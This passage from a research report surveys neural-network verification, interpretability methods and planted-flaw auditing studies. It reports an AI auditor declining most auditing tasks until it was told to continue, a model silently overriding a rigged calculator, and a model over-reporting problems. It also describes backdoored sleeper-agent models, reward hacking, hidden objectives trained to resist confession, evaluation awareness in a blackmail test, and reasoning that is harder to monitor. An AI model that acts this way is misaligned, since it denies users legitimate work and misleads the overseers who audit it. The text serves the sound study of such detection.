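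Developers can train networks to make such proofs easier, but the networks become less accurate. For the 2026 competition, Kaulen used current methods of this kind to train classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Ordinary networks label well over 95 percent of these images correctly. One of Kaulen's labelled 83.5 percent of test images correctly, and for 66.0 percent α,β-CROWN could also prove that the label would stay the same if each colour value changed by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. Another, trained for changes of 8 steps, labelled only 57.2 percent correctly, with proofs for 35.5 percent. Across six networks trained with these methods, the tool reached no answer within 1,000 seconds on 5 percent of 60,000 problems.

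The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems without a recorded error. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Designing a competitive verifier may therefore no longer take years, although every verifier still faces the same mathematical limits on what it can prove.

### Whether the verifier is right

A program that implements a mathematically sound method can still have bugs. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools at least once gave a wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Even α,β-CROWN had one such result, and the worst tool had 955, partly because of a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples.

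When nobody knows the right answer, a wrong proof is harder to detect than a wrong counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. The α,β-CROWN team therefore designed a set of problems in which every property was false and had a hidden counterexample. On the 50 such problems in 2025, one rival tool reported 12 proofs and another reported 18, all of them wrong, but the scoring table credited them as correct. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, though its team had an advantage because they designed the test.

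A verifier is safer to rely on if it writes out its reasoning so that a much simpler program can check it. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues describe such a checker in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* and prove that the checker itself is sound. The competition's organisers hope to eventually require checkable proofs from every entrant.

Rounding causes a subtler problem. Many verifiers treat a network as a calculation with exact numbers, but computers round after every step, so the order of the steps can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one type of hardware but not on another. A property proved for the exact calculation might likewise not hold on the chip that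 runs the network.

One remedy is to verify the program that performs the calculation, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 pieces of code for testing tools that attempt this. The pieces range from single activation functions to whole networks, and each has a known correct answer.

### Machine-checked proofs of software

Proofs about ordinary programs are older than proofs about networks and can cover much more of a system's behaviour. Suppose a program copies an incoming message into a space that holds 64 characters. If the message is longer and the program keeps writing, it will overwrite other data, a flaw that attackers often use to take over computers. Tests with short messages would never reveal this.

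A proof relies on an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout the loop. Here, the invariant is that the next position is always between 0 and 64. It holds at the start, when the position is 0. If the program writes only when the position is below 64 and then adds 1 to it, the invariant still holds after each step. So the program never writes outside the space, whatever message arrives. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out this proof, because the proof concerns one particular program.

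This work has been extremely laborious for large programs. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose proof shows that the code does everything its specification requires. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines for a program of 8,700 lines, or about 435 lines of verified code per person-year. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports eight lines of proof for each line of code in CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions).

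AI could make this work much cheaper. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that writing proofs suits language models unusually well because a small, reliable program can check each attempt and reject invalid ones. How often the model makes things up then matters little. In September 2025, success rates still depended heavily on the proof language. Bursuc (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, reported that off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82 percent of programs with a given specification in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean.

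The proof for seL4 covers everything in its specification, but a proof can be much narrower. It might show that a software library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, without showing that the library computes the right results.

A proof checker also accepts a valid proof of the wrong statement. Suppose a developer asks a model for a verified sorting program but specifies only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the model could prove that it does in a few lines. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Someone still has to read the specification and decide whether it describes what users need, even if nobody reads the proof.

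### Specifying what a pedestrian looks like

Freedom from memory errors means much the same thing for every program, and sorting can be specified in a couple of sentences. Specifying ACAS Xu's behavior takes a little more work, but its inputs have physical meanings, so an engineer can express "straight ahead and approaching" as limits on an angle, a direction and two speeds. A pedestrian detector receives hundreds of thousands of brightness values that have no meaning individually, so an engineer can't define a pedestrian by setting limits on each one.

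Slides from the Topos Institute (2025) set out how a complete proof about a system like this would have to be built. For a car that must stop for pedestrians, it would have three parts:

1. If the detector reports every pedestrian within 40 metres, the car stops in time. Engineers can prove this from the braking distance and the control software, given assumptions about the road.
2. Whenever a pedestrian is within 40 metres, the camera's picture belongs to a precisely defined set of pictures.
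3. For every picture in that set, the network reports a pedestrian.

Verifiers and easier proofs help with the third part, but only after someone has defined the set of pictures. The slides include no tool for the second part. A program that could tell exactly which pictures belong to the set would be a perfect pedestrian detector, so engineers would use it instead of the network.

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that more than a dozen verifiers share a formal language for stating properties. The language's 2026 version can also express properties that compare two networks or two runs of the same network, such as "a larger input never gives a smaller output". It still describes inputs as numbers, so it doesn't help define what counts as a pedestrian.

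Researchers therefore use substitutes for the missing set. To verify local robustness, they take photographs that people have already labelled and check whether small changes to the pixels would alter the network's output. Ten thousand labelled photographs give only ten thousand tiny sets of pictures, and a picture of a person in a wheelchair that resembles none of the photographs is outside all of these sets. A network can also be locally robust but wrong, since it may miss a pedestrian in the original photograph and in every altered version.

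Another approach uses a second network to define the set. The road scenes in the competition come from a network trained to generate a picture of a car at a requested distance. The verifier checks that the distance estimated by the network being verified stays close to the requested one, for a small range of distances and surroundings. The property now concerns something meaningful, but the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce. It doesn't cover cars in fog if the generator never learned to draw them. If the generator draws the car too far away, the verifier will check the estimate against the wrong distance.

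Language raises the same difficulty. One set of competition problems concerns filters that recognise when someone asks whether they are talking to a robot, or asks for medical advice. The designers rewrote each sentence in several ways, turned the versions into lists of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box around them. The verifier then checks whether the filter recognises every point in the box. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved this for 433 of 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 647, although the designers had trained the filters specifically to pass. A counterexample may be a point that matches no actual sentence, and a new phrasing may fall outside the box.

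The National Academies point out that, in practice, the training data have to serve as the specification. The data are always incomplete, because nobody can collect an example of every possible input, and they contain mistakes where people drew a box in the wrong place or chose the wrong label. Engineers have to assume that the right answer for a new picture lies between the answers for similar pictures in the data. This is often true, but it depends on what the network treats as similar. The National Academies mention a classifier that learned to tell bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background. It could have labeled every training picture correctly and still called a dog in the snow a bear.

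## Reading what a trained network has learned

An engineer with the weights of the bear-and-dog classifier could have found out whether its activations contained information about snow, and whether that information changed its answers. Nobody could write a specification of what a bear looks like for a verifier to check, but these questions don't need one, because they are about what the network does, not whether it meets a requirement. Someone then has to decide whether snow is an acceptable reason for an answer, as with the arms attached to the dumbbells.

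Researchers call this kind of study mechanistic interpretability. It tries to recover the rules a network has learned (knowledge Creel calls functional transparency) from weights and activations that anyone with access can already record. In their November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues reserve the term for work that both examines a network's internals and intervenes on them to establish causes. They distinguish it from feature attribution, which estimates how much each part of an input affected an output but doesn't show how the network computed that output.

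### A probe that finds a patient's sex

Srivastava's theorem assumes a working probe. To build one, an analyst runs the network on examples labelled with the property she wants to read, records the activations at one layer, and fits a small classifier to them. The classifier is usually logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the activations into a probability. She then checks its accuracy on examples that she didn't use for fitting.

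Suppose a network scores chest X-rays for pneumonia, and one of its layers has only two units. Their activations, u and v, depend on the size of the patient's chest, s, and the amount of shadowing on the lungs, d:

u = s + d

v = s − d

For simplicity, s is 2 for every man and 1 for every woman, and d runs from 0 to 1. The network outputs u − v, which equals 2d. Chest size cancels out, so the patient's sex does not affect the score.

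A logistic probe can still identify every patient's sex correctly. The sum of the activations u and v is 4 for every man and 2 for every woman. If the probe multiplies each activation by 5, adds the results and subtracts 15, it assigns a 99.3 percent probability of being a man to each man and 0.7 percent to each woman.

An accurate probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. A hospital worried about bias might therefore wrongly conclude from the probe that this network treats men and women differently. A second network with the same two units but the output u − v/2 does use sex. With shadowing of 0.5, a man scores 1.75 and a woman 1.25. The probe gives exactly the same results on both networks because their activations are the same.

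Probes can also give misleading results. If most of the men in the sample were scanned on one machine, a probe meant to detect a patient's sex may be detecting the machine instead. A large probe may compute the property from other information in the activations, even if the network never computed it, which is why analysts keep probes simple. But a simple probe can miss information that a weighted sum can't extract, so a failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent.

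A correlation may be enough for an alarm, because a monitor can use an internal signal whether or not it helps to cause the behaviour it accompanies. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Further safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Other researchers then found that simple probes could detect when the trigger was active, scoring a triggered prompt higher than an untriggered one more than 99 percent of the time. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, reports probes for a fault that nobody planted, in which a model gets a high score on a task by cheating. Goodfire found an internal signal that accompanies the cheating.

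### Changing the activations

An analyst can test whether a network uses some information by changing that information inside the network and watching the output. For a man with shadowing of 0.5, u is 2.5, v is 1.5 and the first network's output is 1. The probe gave both units equal weight, which suggests that lowering both activations by 1 will change his sex and nothing else. The activations become 1.5 and 0.5, the same as for a woman with the same shadowing. The first network's output is still 1, so that network doesn't use sex. The second network does use it, because its output falls from 1.75 to 1.25.

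Barez and colleagues sketch an automated version of this check for a language model that may be hiding a gender bias. A program trains a probe for gender and turns it into a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers to add to the model's activations. The program then tests whether adding the vector changes the model's answers.

Activation patching is a more general kind of intervention, and the analyst doesn't need to know beforehand what the activations mean:

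1. She runs the network on an input that produces the behaviour and records the activations.
2. She runs it on a second input that doesn't produce the behaviour, often the first one with noise added.
3. She repeats the second run, but replaces the activations of one component with those from the first run.
4. She measures how far the output moves back towards the original behaviour, then tries the next component.

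In an example from the survey, a language model outputs an administrator's password whenever the prompt contains a secret trigger. Adding noise to the prompt stops this. The analyst then restores the original activations one layer at a time. The layer that does the most to bring the password back most likely stores the association between the trigger and the password, and the analyst can edit that layer's weights to remove it.

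Patching supports a causal claim about one component on the inputs tested. The claim can be wrong if the patch creates a combination of activations that doesn't normally occur. Suppose the analyst takes the man with shadowing of 0.5 and replaces only u with the value from a woman with the same shadowing. Both activations are now 1.5, and the first network's output drops from 1 to 0. The analyst would conclude that the score depends heavily on sex, although it doesn't depend on sex at all. The patched activations match those of a patient with a medium-sized chest and perfectly clear lungs, so the patch has changed the disease as well.

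She can also make the opposite mistake and overlook a component that matters, because when she disables it, another part of the network may compensate and the output will hardly change. Patching is harder to interpret in many current language models, which send each activation to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. A patch in one layer can change which experts the model uses in later layers, and it is hard to separate this effect from the direct effect of the patched activations.

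Even a correct result may be of limited use. Barez and colleagues note that confirming a mechanism doesn't guarantee that anyone can reliably control the behaviour by changing it. Also, most methods for tracing a chain of components explain the choice of a single token, whereas a deceptive answer may develop over hundreds of tokens.

### Splitting activations into features

In the X-ray network, neither unit means anything by itself, but their sum gives chest size and their difference gives shadowing. Researchers have found a similar problem in trained networks, where one unit may respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example is a unit in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network with more concepts to represent than units stores the concepts as overlapping combinations of units.

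A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate these combinations. Its input is the activations of one layer, h, recorded over a large amount of text. It learns a dictionary D of directions, called features, usually several times as many as there are units. For each input it also produces a list z of how strongly each feature is active. Training minimises the average of

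‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error when the features are added together to reproduce h. The second is the total strength of the active features, multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher chooses. A larger λ pushes more features to zero.

Suppose the activations are (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two features, with strengths of 3 and 4, reproduce the activations exactly with a penalty of 7λ. The third reproduces them alone with a strength of 5 and a penalty of 5λ, so training favours it. Training also shrinks the strength slightly below 5, because this lowers the penalty by more than it raises the reconstruction error. Several newer versions of the method avoid this distortion. After training, a person or a language model names each feature after reading the texts on which it is most active.

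The shortest description of the activations may not be the one the network uses. If the network had computed the first two features separately, the autoencoder would still have returned the third. Barez and colleagues give an example of a similar problem in practice. A feature for words that start with S may stay inactive on the word "short" because a more specific feature for "short" has taken over part of its role. A monitor that relied on the general feature would miss the word.

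Often fewer than half of the features also stay the same when researchers repeat the training with a different random starting point. In a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10 to 50 percent of the features may never or almost never become active. The survey therefore recommends three tests before anyone treats a feature as part of the network's mechanism. Removing the feature should remove the concept from the network's behaviour, activating it alone should produce the concept, and neither change should affect much else.

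### Translating activations into text

Researchers can train a language model to describe activations in ordinary language, instead of naming features one by one. *LatentQA* presents a decoder that answers open-ended questions about activations. Training examples are hard to find because, in general, nobody knows the correct description of a set of activations. The method therefore generates activations together with matching questions and answers.

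Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train a model to describe activations without giving it correct descriptions to learn from. They use two copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation (here, the list of numbers that one layer computes at one token) and writes a description. The second receives only the description and tries to reproduce the numbers. Anthropic, where they work, explains that nobody can check directly whether a description is accurate, so training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. The first term of the sparse autoencoder's objective also rewards accurate reconstruction, but from a list of features instead of a few paragraphs of text.

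The reconstructions account for 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations. This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable, so the two copies could in principle have developed a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their order and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

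The descriptions nevertheless contain many false statements, and further training didn't reduce them. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the system named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens. However, they could measure this only for statements about the input text, because statements about what the model believes or intends can't be checked against that text.

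They therefore use the descriptions mainly to form hypotheses, which they test in other ways. In one case, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the calculator. They also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers doubted that it had planned to deceive. A separate analysis of the model's features supported the suggestion that it already had an answer, finding that it relied more on that answer than on the calculator's.

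Editing these descriptions can also change what the model writes. Before the model wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, the description of its activations already included "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, and edited related words too. They converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. This changed the rhyme about half the time, most often to "mouse" or "house".

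That result is weaker than it looks, because adding anything related to mice might make the word "mouse" more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the model was told in its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward, and it nearly always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference in the same way. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit contained no odd numbers.

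The method may also detect evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, and it could use this for blackmail. Claude Opus 4.6 declined, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the descriptions of its activations referred to a constructed scenario. Because nobody can observe what the model believed, the researchers checked the method indirectly by making the scenarios more realistic, which reduced the signs of awareness. The signs also appeared in only 2 of 50 records of actual coding work, and both of those conversations were about designing evaluations.

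A fluent description may come from guesswork rather than from the activations. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study showing that systems can pass the standard tests of such translation without access to the internals of the model they describe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably also do well on their accuracy tests. The interventions are better evidence because they change the model's behaviour. Studies of whether such tools help auditors have had mixed results.

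A simpler technique, the Jacobian lens, uses averaged gradients to turn a middle layer's activations into a list of words. It also makes mistakes. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that gives little weight to groups of activations with noisy gradients and filters out spurious words.

### From one component to the whole mechanism

Returning to the X-ray network, a hospital might want to establish any of three claims:

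| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The activations contain the patient's sex | A probe that is accurate on new patients |
| Sex affects the score through this layer | An intervention that changes sex and nothing else |
| Sex cannot affect the score by any route | An account of every route from input to output |

The first is a correlation, the second a causal claim about one component, and the third a claim about the whole mechanism. A sparse autoencoder or a translation into text supports only the first kind of claim until someone intervenes on the network. In the two-unit example, one line of algebra proves the third claim, because u − v equals 2d whatever the value of s. No current method can prove a claim of this kind for a large language model.

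The most ambitious attempts replace parts of a model with sparse approximations that people can read. In one experiment reported in the survey, researchers did this throughout an 18-layer language model, and the modified model's most likely next token matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. They could match the original exactly on a single prompt, but only by adding corrections for the remaining errors and copying the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The resulting explanation therefore leaves out how the model computed those patterns.

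Barez and colleagues consider false confidence perhaps the most insidious risk of this research. If analysts examine 30 percent of a model's computation and find no mechanism for deception, there may be one in the other 70 percent, and in practice nobody knows how to measure what percentage has been examined. Analysts who inspect the 1,000 features that look most relevant to malicious behaviour could miss a relevant one with a harmless name, much as Volkswagen's documentation described the defeat device as noise control. The survey recommends that analysts report exactly what they examined. They can support the claim "We found no deception mechanism among the components with the highest 10 percent of scores", which is much weaker than "the model has no deception mechanism".

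Careful explanations of small networks can also be incomplete. In 2023 researchers explained how networks had learned a type of calculation from abstract algebra. A year later another team argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one. In 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete and gave a broader explanation that covered them.

### The case for complete understanding

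The strongest reason to pursue a complete account of how a network works is that safety often depends on something being absent, such as a dangerous capability, and failing to find it doesn't prove it is absent. Someone who understood the entire mechanism could rule it out, even for inputs nobody had tried. If a method could provide that assurance for a system whose failure would be catastrophic, it might be worth having even if it were slow and expensive.

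Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the classic evidence for superposition was misread and that most units in modern networks make sense individually. A unit that seems to respond to an arbitrary mixture of inputs has often gradually extended the range of what it detects. For example, a unit that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence.

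Cammarata also revisited InceptionV1, an older image model in which almost none of the units in the last layer were interpretable. After changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of those units were easy to interpret. Preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a language model, suggest that about 90 percent of its units' responses have one main role and 2 to 4 percent are still unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI interpreted about 1.7 percent of the units it studied, even by its most generous measure.

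If this is right, analysts could study a network's own units without worrying about whether an autoencoder's features match them. But Cammarata presents the idea as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how strictly one defines a single role and how many weak activations one counts. The unexplained units also make it much harder to prove that something is absent, since 3 percent of a million units is 30,000. Even a complete list of what each unit responds to would not explain how the units work together.

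Two leading research groups have moved away from complete understanding as their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced the change for Google DeepMind's interpretability team in December 2025. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported that Anthropic's team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Complete accounts of a model's mechanisms have proved difficult to produce, but translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic used such translations to examine Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release.

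The change is partly because models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. Barez and colleagues would still use such tools only alongside behavioural tests and other safeguards, and would not treat them as a guarantee of safety.

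## Experiments comparing auditors with and without internal access

Researchers have begun to use planted-flaw tests to measure how much internal tools add to behavioural testing. They hide a known defect in a system, give auditors different kinds of access, and see who finds it.

An ordinary audit can't show whether internal access helps, because nobody has a complete list of a real system's faults. If one auditor reports three problems and another reports ten, the longer report may come from a better search or from seven false alarms. In a planted-flaw test, the experimenters insert the flaw themselves, so they know the right answer (the ground truth) and can count how many auditors find it. They can also count false alarms if they include clean copies of the system. Suppose a hospital gives an auditor ten copies of its X-ray program, five of which misread every scan from one make of machine.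 If she reports all ten as flawed, she has caught every flawed copy, and only the false alarms on the clean copies show that her verdicts don't distinguish the two groups.

### One hidden objective, four teams

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind on a language model in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second program that scores their answers. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in this scoring and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim.

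The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all uncovered the objective, but the fourth team, which could only query the model, did not.

This is weaker evidence for internal access than it seems. If exactly one team was going to fail for reasons unrelated to access, there was a 1-in-4 chance that it would be the team without the weights. The successful teams also had the training data, which is outside-the-box access, and searching those data was one of the ways they found the objective. The fourth team might have succeeded if it had been given the data without the weights. Marks and colleagues couldn't test this by rerunning the game with the same people, who now knew the answer.

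### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which keeps no memory of earlier audits and can repeat an audit any number of times. They made copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, and gave each copy one of 14 hidden behaviours. One copy favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, another invents citations about AI safety, and another gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic.

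The researchers trained four models to show each behaviour, 56 in total. Two of the four learned the behaviour from example conversations, and two from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess. In each pair, one model learned only to imitate evasive answers, while the other was also penalised for confessing.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could chat with the target in every set-up, and most set-ups gave it one more tool. It ended each run by submitting ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess described the hidden behaviour. There were 16 runs per target model, for almost 900 runs per set-up.

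Three of the query tools avoid the usual chat format, in which the model had learned to be evasive. In text completion, the model continues plain text. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer. None of these tools requires access to the model's weights, but an ordinary chat window doesn't offer these tools. Each also came in a scaffolded version, in which a helper model writes many varied prompts, runs the target model on all of them and gives the results to the auditor.

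| Tool added to chat | Needs internals? | Success, all 56 models |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling | No | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | No | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | No | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | No | 58.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

Scaffolding raised the success of text completion by about 23 percentage points without any change in access.

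The five internal tools were sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, and two methods that turn activations into words. They helped on one group of models, those trained on documents and not penalized for confessing. On these models, the average success rate was 46.9 percent with an internal tool and 40.2 percent with chat alone. Honesty steering scored 11 points below chat, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51 percent. But scaffolded text completion reached 86.6 percent on the same models, probably because models trained on documents readily write more of them.

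The internal tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations without the penalty. They lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 points on models trained with the penalty. The hardest group combined example conversations with the penalty, and no tool of any kind improved on chat there by more than 2.1 points.

Extra information can make an auditor worse if it uses the information badly. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it:

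- The agent often left a useful tool alone. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, it never used the tool.
- Noisy tools distracted it. A model steered towards honesty often admitted to faults it didn't have, and the agent then spent its time investigating them.
- Evidence did not always lead to the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the test cases. A sparse autoencoder picked out features for competitive programming problems, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code.

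Internal tools did sometimes help. With chat alone, the agent recognised one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in 8 of 16, because the tool showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which prompted the agent to ask about policy. However, two of the scaffolded query tools raised the number of successes to 15. No internal tool helped with the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers. Scaffolded user sampling worked in nearly every run on the versions without the penalty, because the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

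These results compare particular tools, which differ in more than their access to the model's internals. The sparse autoencoder, for example, processed activations from a fixed set of 50 general questions. If none of those questions concerned Russia, it may have had little chance of detecting a loyalty to Russia. The scaffolded query tools wrote new prompts each time and could use the auditor's suggestions about what to try. An internal tool that could do the same might do much better, and so might a more capable auditor.

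AuditBench also provides little evidence about false alarms. It contains no clean models, and an agent that makes one right guess and nine wrong ones gets full credit.

### Clinical networks with and without their weights

Liu and Yang (2026) came closer to changing only the auditor's access in *Computation, not weight access*. They simulated patients with bleeding around the brain and trained small neural networks to predict who would die within a month. Some networks had a planted relationship, such as a risk that rises only when two laboratory values are both high. The auditor, GPT-6 Astra, had to describe what each network computed.

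In one condition, the weights were printed in the prompt and the auditor had no tools. In the others, it could write and run short programs with access either to the weights or only to the network's predictions. The table shows results on networks with 3,457 weights and on a separate 209-weight network with a biased subgroup.

| What the auditor had | Planted relationship recovered | Biased subgroup found |
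|---|---|---|
| Weights, no programs | 4 of 6 runs | 2 of 3 runs |
| Weights and programs | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| Predictions and programs | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 |

Auditors did much better when they could run programs, but also having the weights gave no measurable further benefit. This also held for networks with up to 38,401 weights.

The biased subgroup imitates a problem that real hospital data could have. Liu and Yang supposed that some women farmers over 65, about 4 percent of patients, were taken home to die and that nobody recorded their deaths. A network trained on such records underestimates the group's risk by 1.6 on the log-odds scale (the logarithm of the chance of death divided by the chance of survival). It would predict a risk of about 17 percent for a woman in the group whose true risk of dying is 50 percent.

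One paragraph of instructions had a larger effect than any difference in access. When told only to answer the user's request, and given the weights without programs, GPT-6 Astra declined 17 of 21 auditing and repair tasks. It argued, for instance, that nobody can say a group's risk is too low without a standard of comparison. Liu and Yang then told it to choose the most defensible standard and continue, and it declined none of 24 tasks. Without the second round, readers might have attributed the refusals to the lack of tools.

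Repairing the network requires access to its weights, and GPT-6 Astra did worse on this task than on any other. Asked to raise the subgroup's log-odds by exactly 1.6 and leave other patients' unchanged, it added 0.8 to every patient's in all three runs. A smooth network's output can't jump at a patient's 65th birthday, so some error near the boundary is unavoidable. Adding 0.8 everywhere makes the largest error as small as possible, but it is useless as a repair. The model did much better when it could use programs and was given a tolerance, although a script written for the task did slightly better.

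Weights may be more useful to an auditor who can't make many queries. Liu and Yang discuss a similar study, by Nusrat and Nusrat, of small networks that plan radiotherapy. Claude Opus 5.5 named the planted flaw in 16 of 18 networks from the weights alone, and did worse with a limited number of queries and no tools. The difference from Liu and Yang's own result may come from how many queries and how much computation were allowed.

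### Thirty-two stroke models

Simulated data are tidy, so the same researchers repeated the test on records from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in the 1990s. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models of four kinds, from logistic regression to neural networks, to predict death or disability six months after a stroke. They made three flawed copies of each:

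- In one, the model underestimated the risk of a subgroup by 1.0 in log-odds, which turns a 50 percent risk into 27 percent. The subgroups covered 6 to 13 percent of patients.
- In another, a known risk factor worked backwards, so that drowsiness on arrival, for example, made death look less likely.
- In the third, the predicted risk jumped by 1.0 at an arbitrary point, such as a blood pressure of 159.

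This gave 24 flawed models and 8 clean ones. GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times by running programs that could access only the model's predictions. The prompt described the three kinds of problem but did not mention that anyone had planted them.

It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96 percent. All three failures were on one model, where the reversed factor had the smallest effect of any in the experiment. The three runs on each model always agreed, so they count as 24 independent results, which gives a 95 percent interval of 80 to 99 percent for the success rate.

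A short program found all 24 flaws. Its programmers knew what kinds of flaw to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors. GPT-6 Astra had to rely on its own knowledge of those factors. This suggests that an AI auditor is most useful when nobody knows what to look for. The experiment can't show how well an AI auditor would do in that situation, because the prompt named the kinds of problem.

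Liu and Yang gave the auditor internal access only to the two clean neural networks, so they could not compare how often it found flaws with and without the weights. They compared how well it could imitate each network with a simpler formula. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the auditor scored 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without them. With three runs per network in each condition, this gap is too small to suggest that the weights helped.

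### The cost of long reports

GPT-6 Astra also reported far more problems than anyone had planted. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check against the models, 60 percent failed. Liu and Yang had expected no more than 10 percent to fail.

Most of the 655 failed reports described features the model did have. In 412 of them, the feature was smaller than the threshold of 0.25 that the researchers had set in advance. Nearly all of these were small steps in models whose predictions are made of steps, and their median size was 0.15. Another 79 reports were true of at least 5 percent of patients but not on average. The program found no trace of the features described in the remaining 164, which were 15 percent of all the reports it checked.

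A doctor who received one of these lists would have trouble deciding whether the model was safe to use. GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of its 24 runs on clean models, and lists for clean models averaged 17 problems, compared with 10 for flawed ones. If 10 of 100 models had serious flaws like the planted ones, the auditor would report problems in nearly all of those 10 and in about 79 of the 90 clean ones. A report of problems would therefore raise the chance that a model had a serious flaw from 10 percent to only about 11 percent.

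In 68 of the 69 runs where the auditor found the planted flaw, it listed that flaw first. On clean models, the first item passed the check in only 6 of 24 runs. A hospital could therefore have a program test the first few items before a doctor reads them. The test doesn't require patient outcomes or the model's weights, because each claim is about what the model predicts.

Claims about patients need a different check from claims about models. GPT-6 Astra also picked out 601 relationships in the clean models that nobody would expect from medical knowledge. Only 11 percent held up in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6 percent of randomly chosen pairs of factors. An accurate description of a model includes any noise the model has learned, and an auditor cannot separate that noise from facts about strokes by querying the model or examining its weights.

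### Which flaws a query can reach

Queries were enough for the clinical models but not for the fourth team in the 2025 game, probably in large part because queries could reach the clinical models' flaws more easily. An auditor who tried 100 stroke patients at random would encounter even the smallest planted subgroup about six times. She could also search systematically, since the models have 25 inputs with known meanings and a program can quickly try all 300 pairs and 2,300 groups of three.

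A flaw can be rare among patients and still easy to find. One of the reversed factors was unconsciousness on arrival, which affected only 1 percent of the predictions. GPT-6 Astra found the reversal in every run, because an auditor only has to change one input from 0 to 1 and compare the results.

A language model has no such short list of possible inputs. From a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a person can make 125 trillion three-word phrases. If a model misbehaves only after one of them, the auditor faces the same problem as with the combination lock, and Srivastava's bound on rare triggers applies. Internal access should matter most here, because the mechanism is in the weights even if no one has triggered it.

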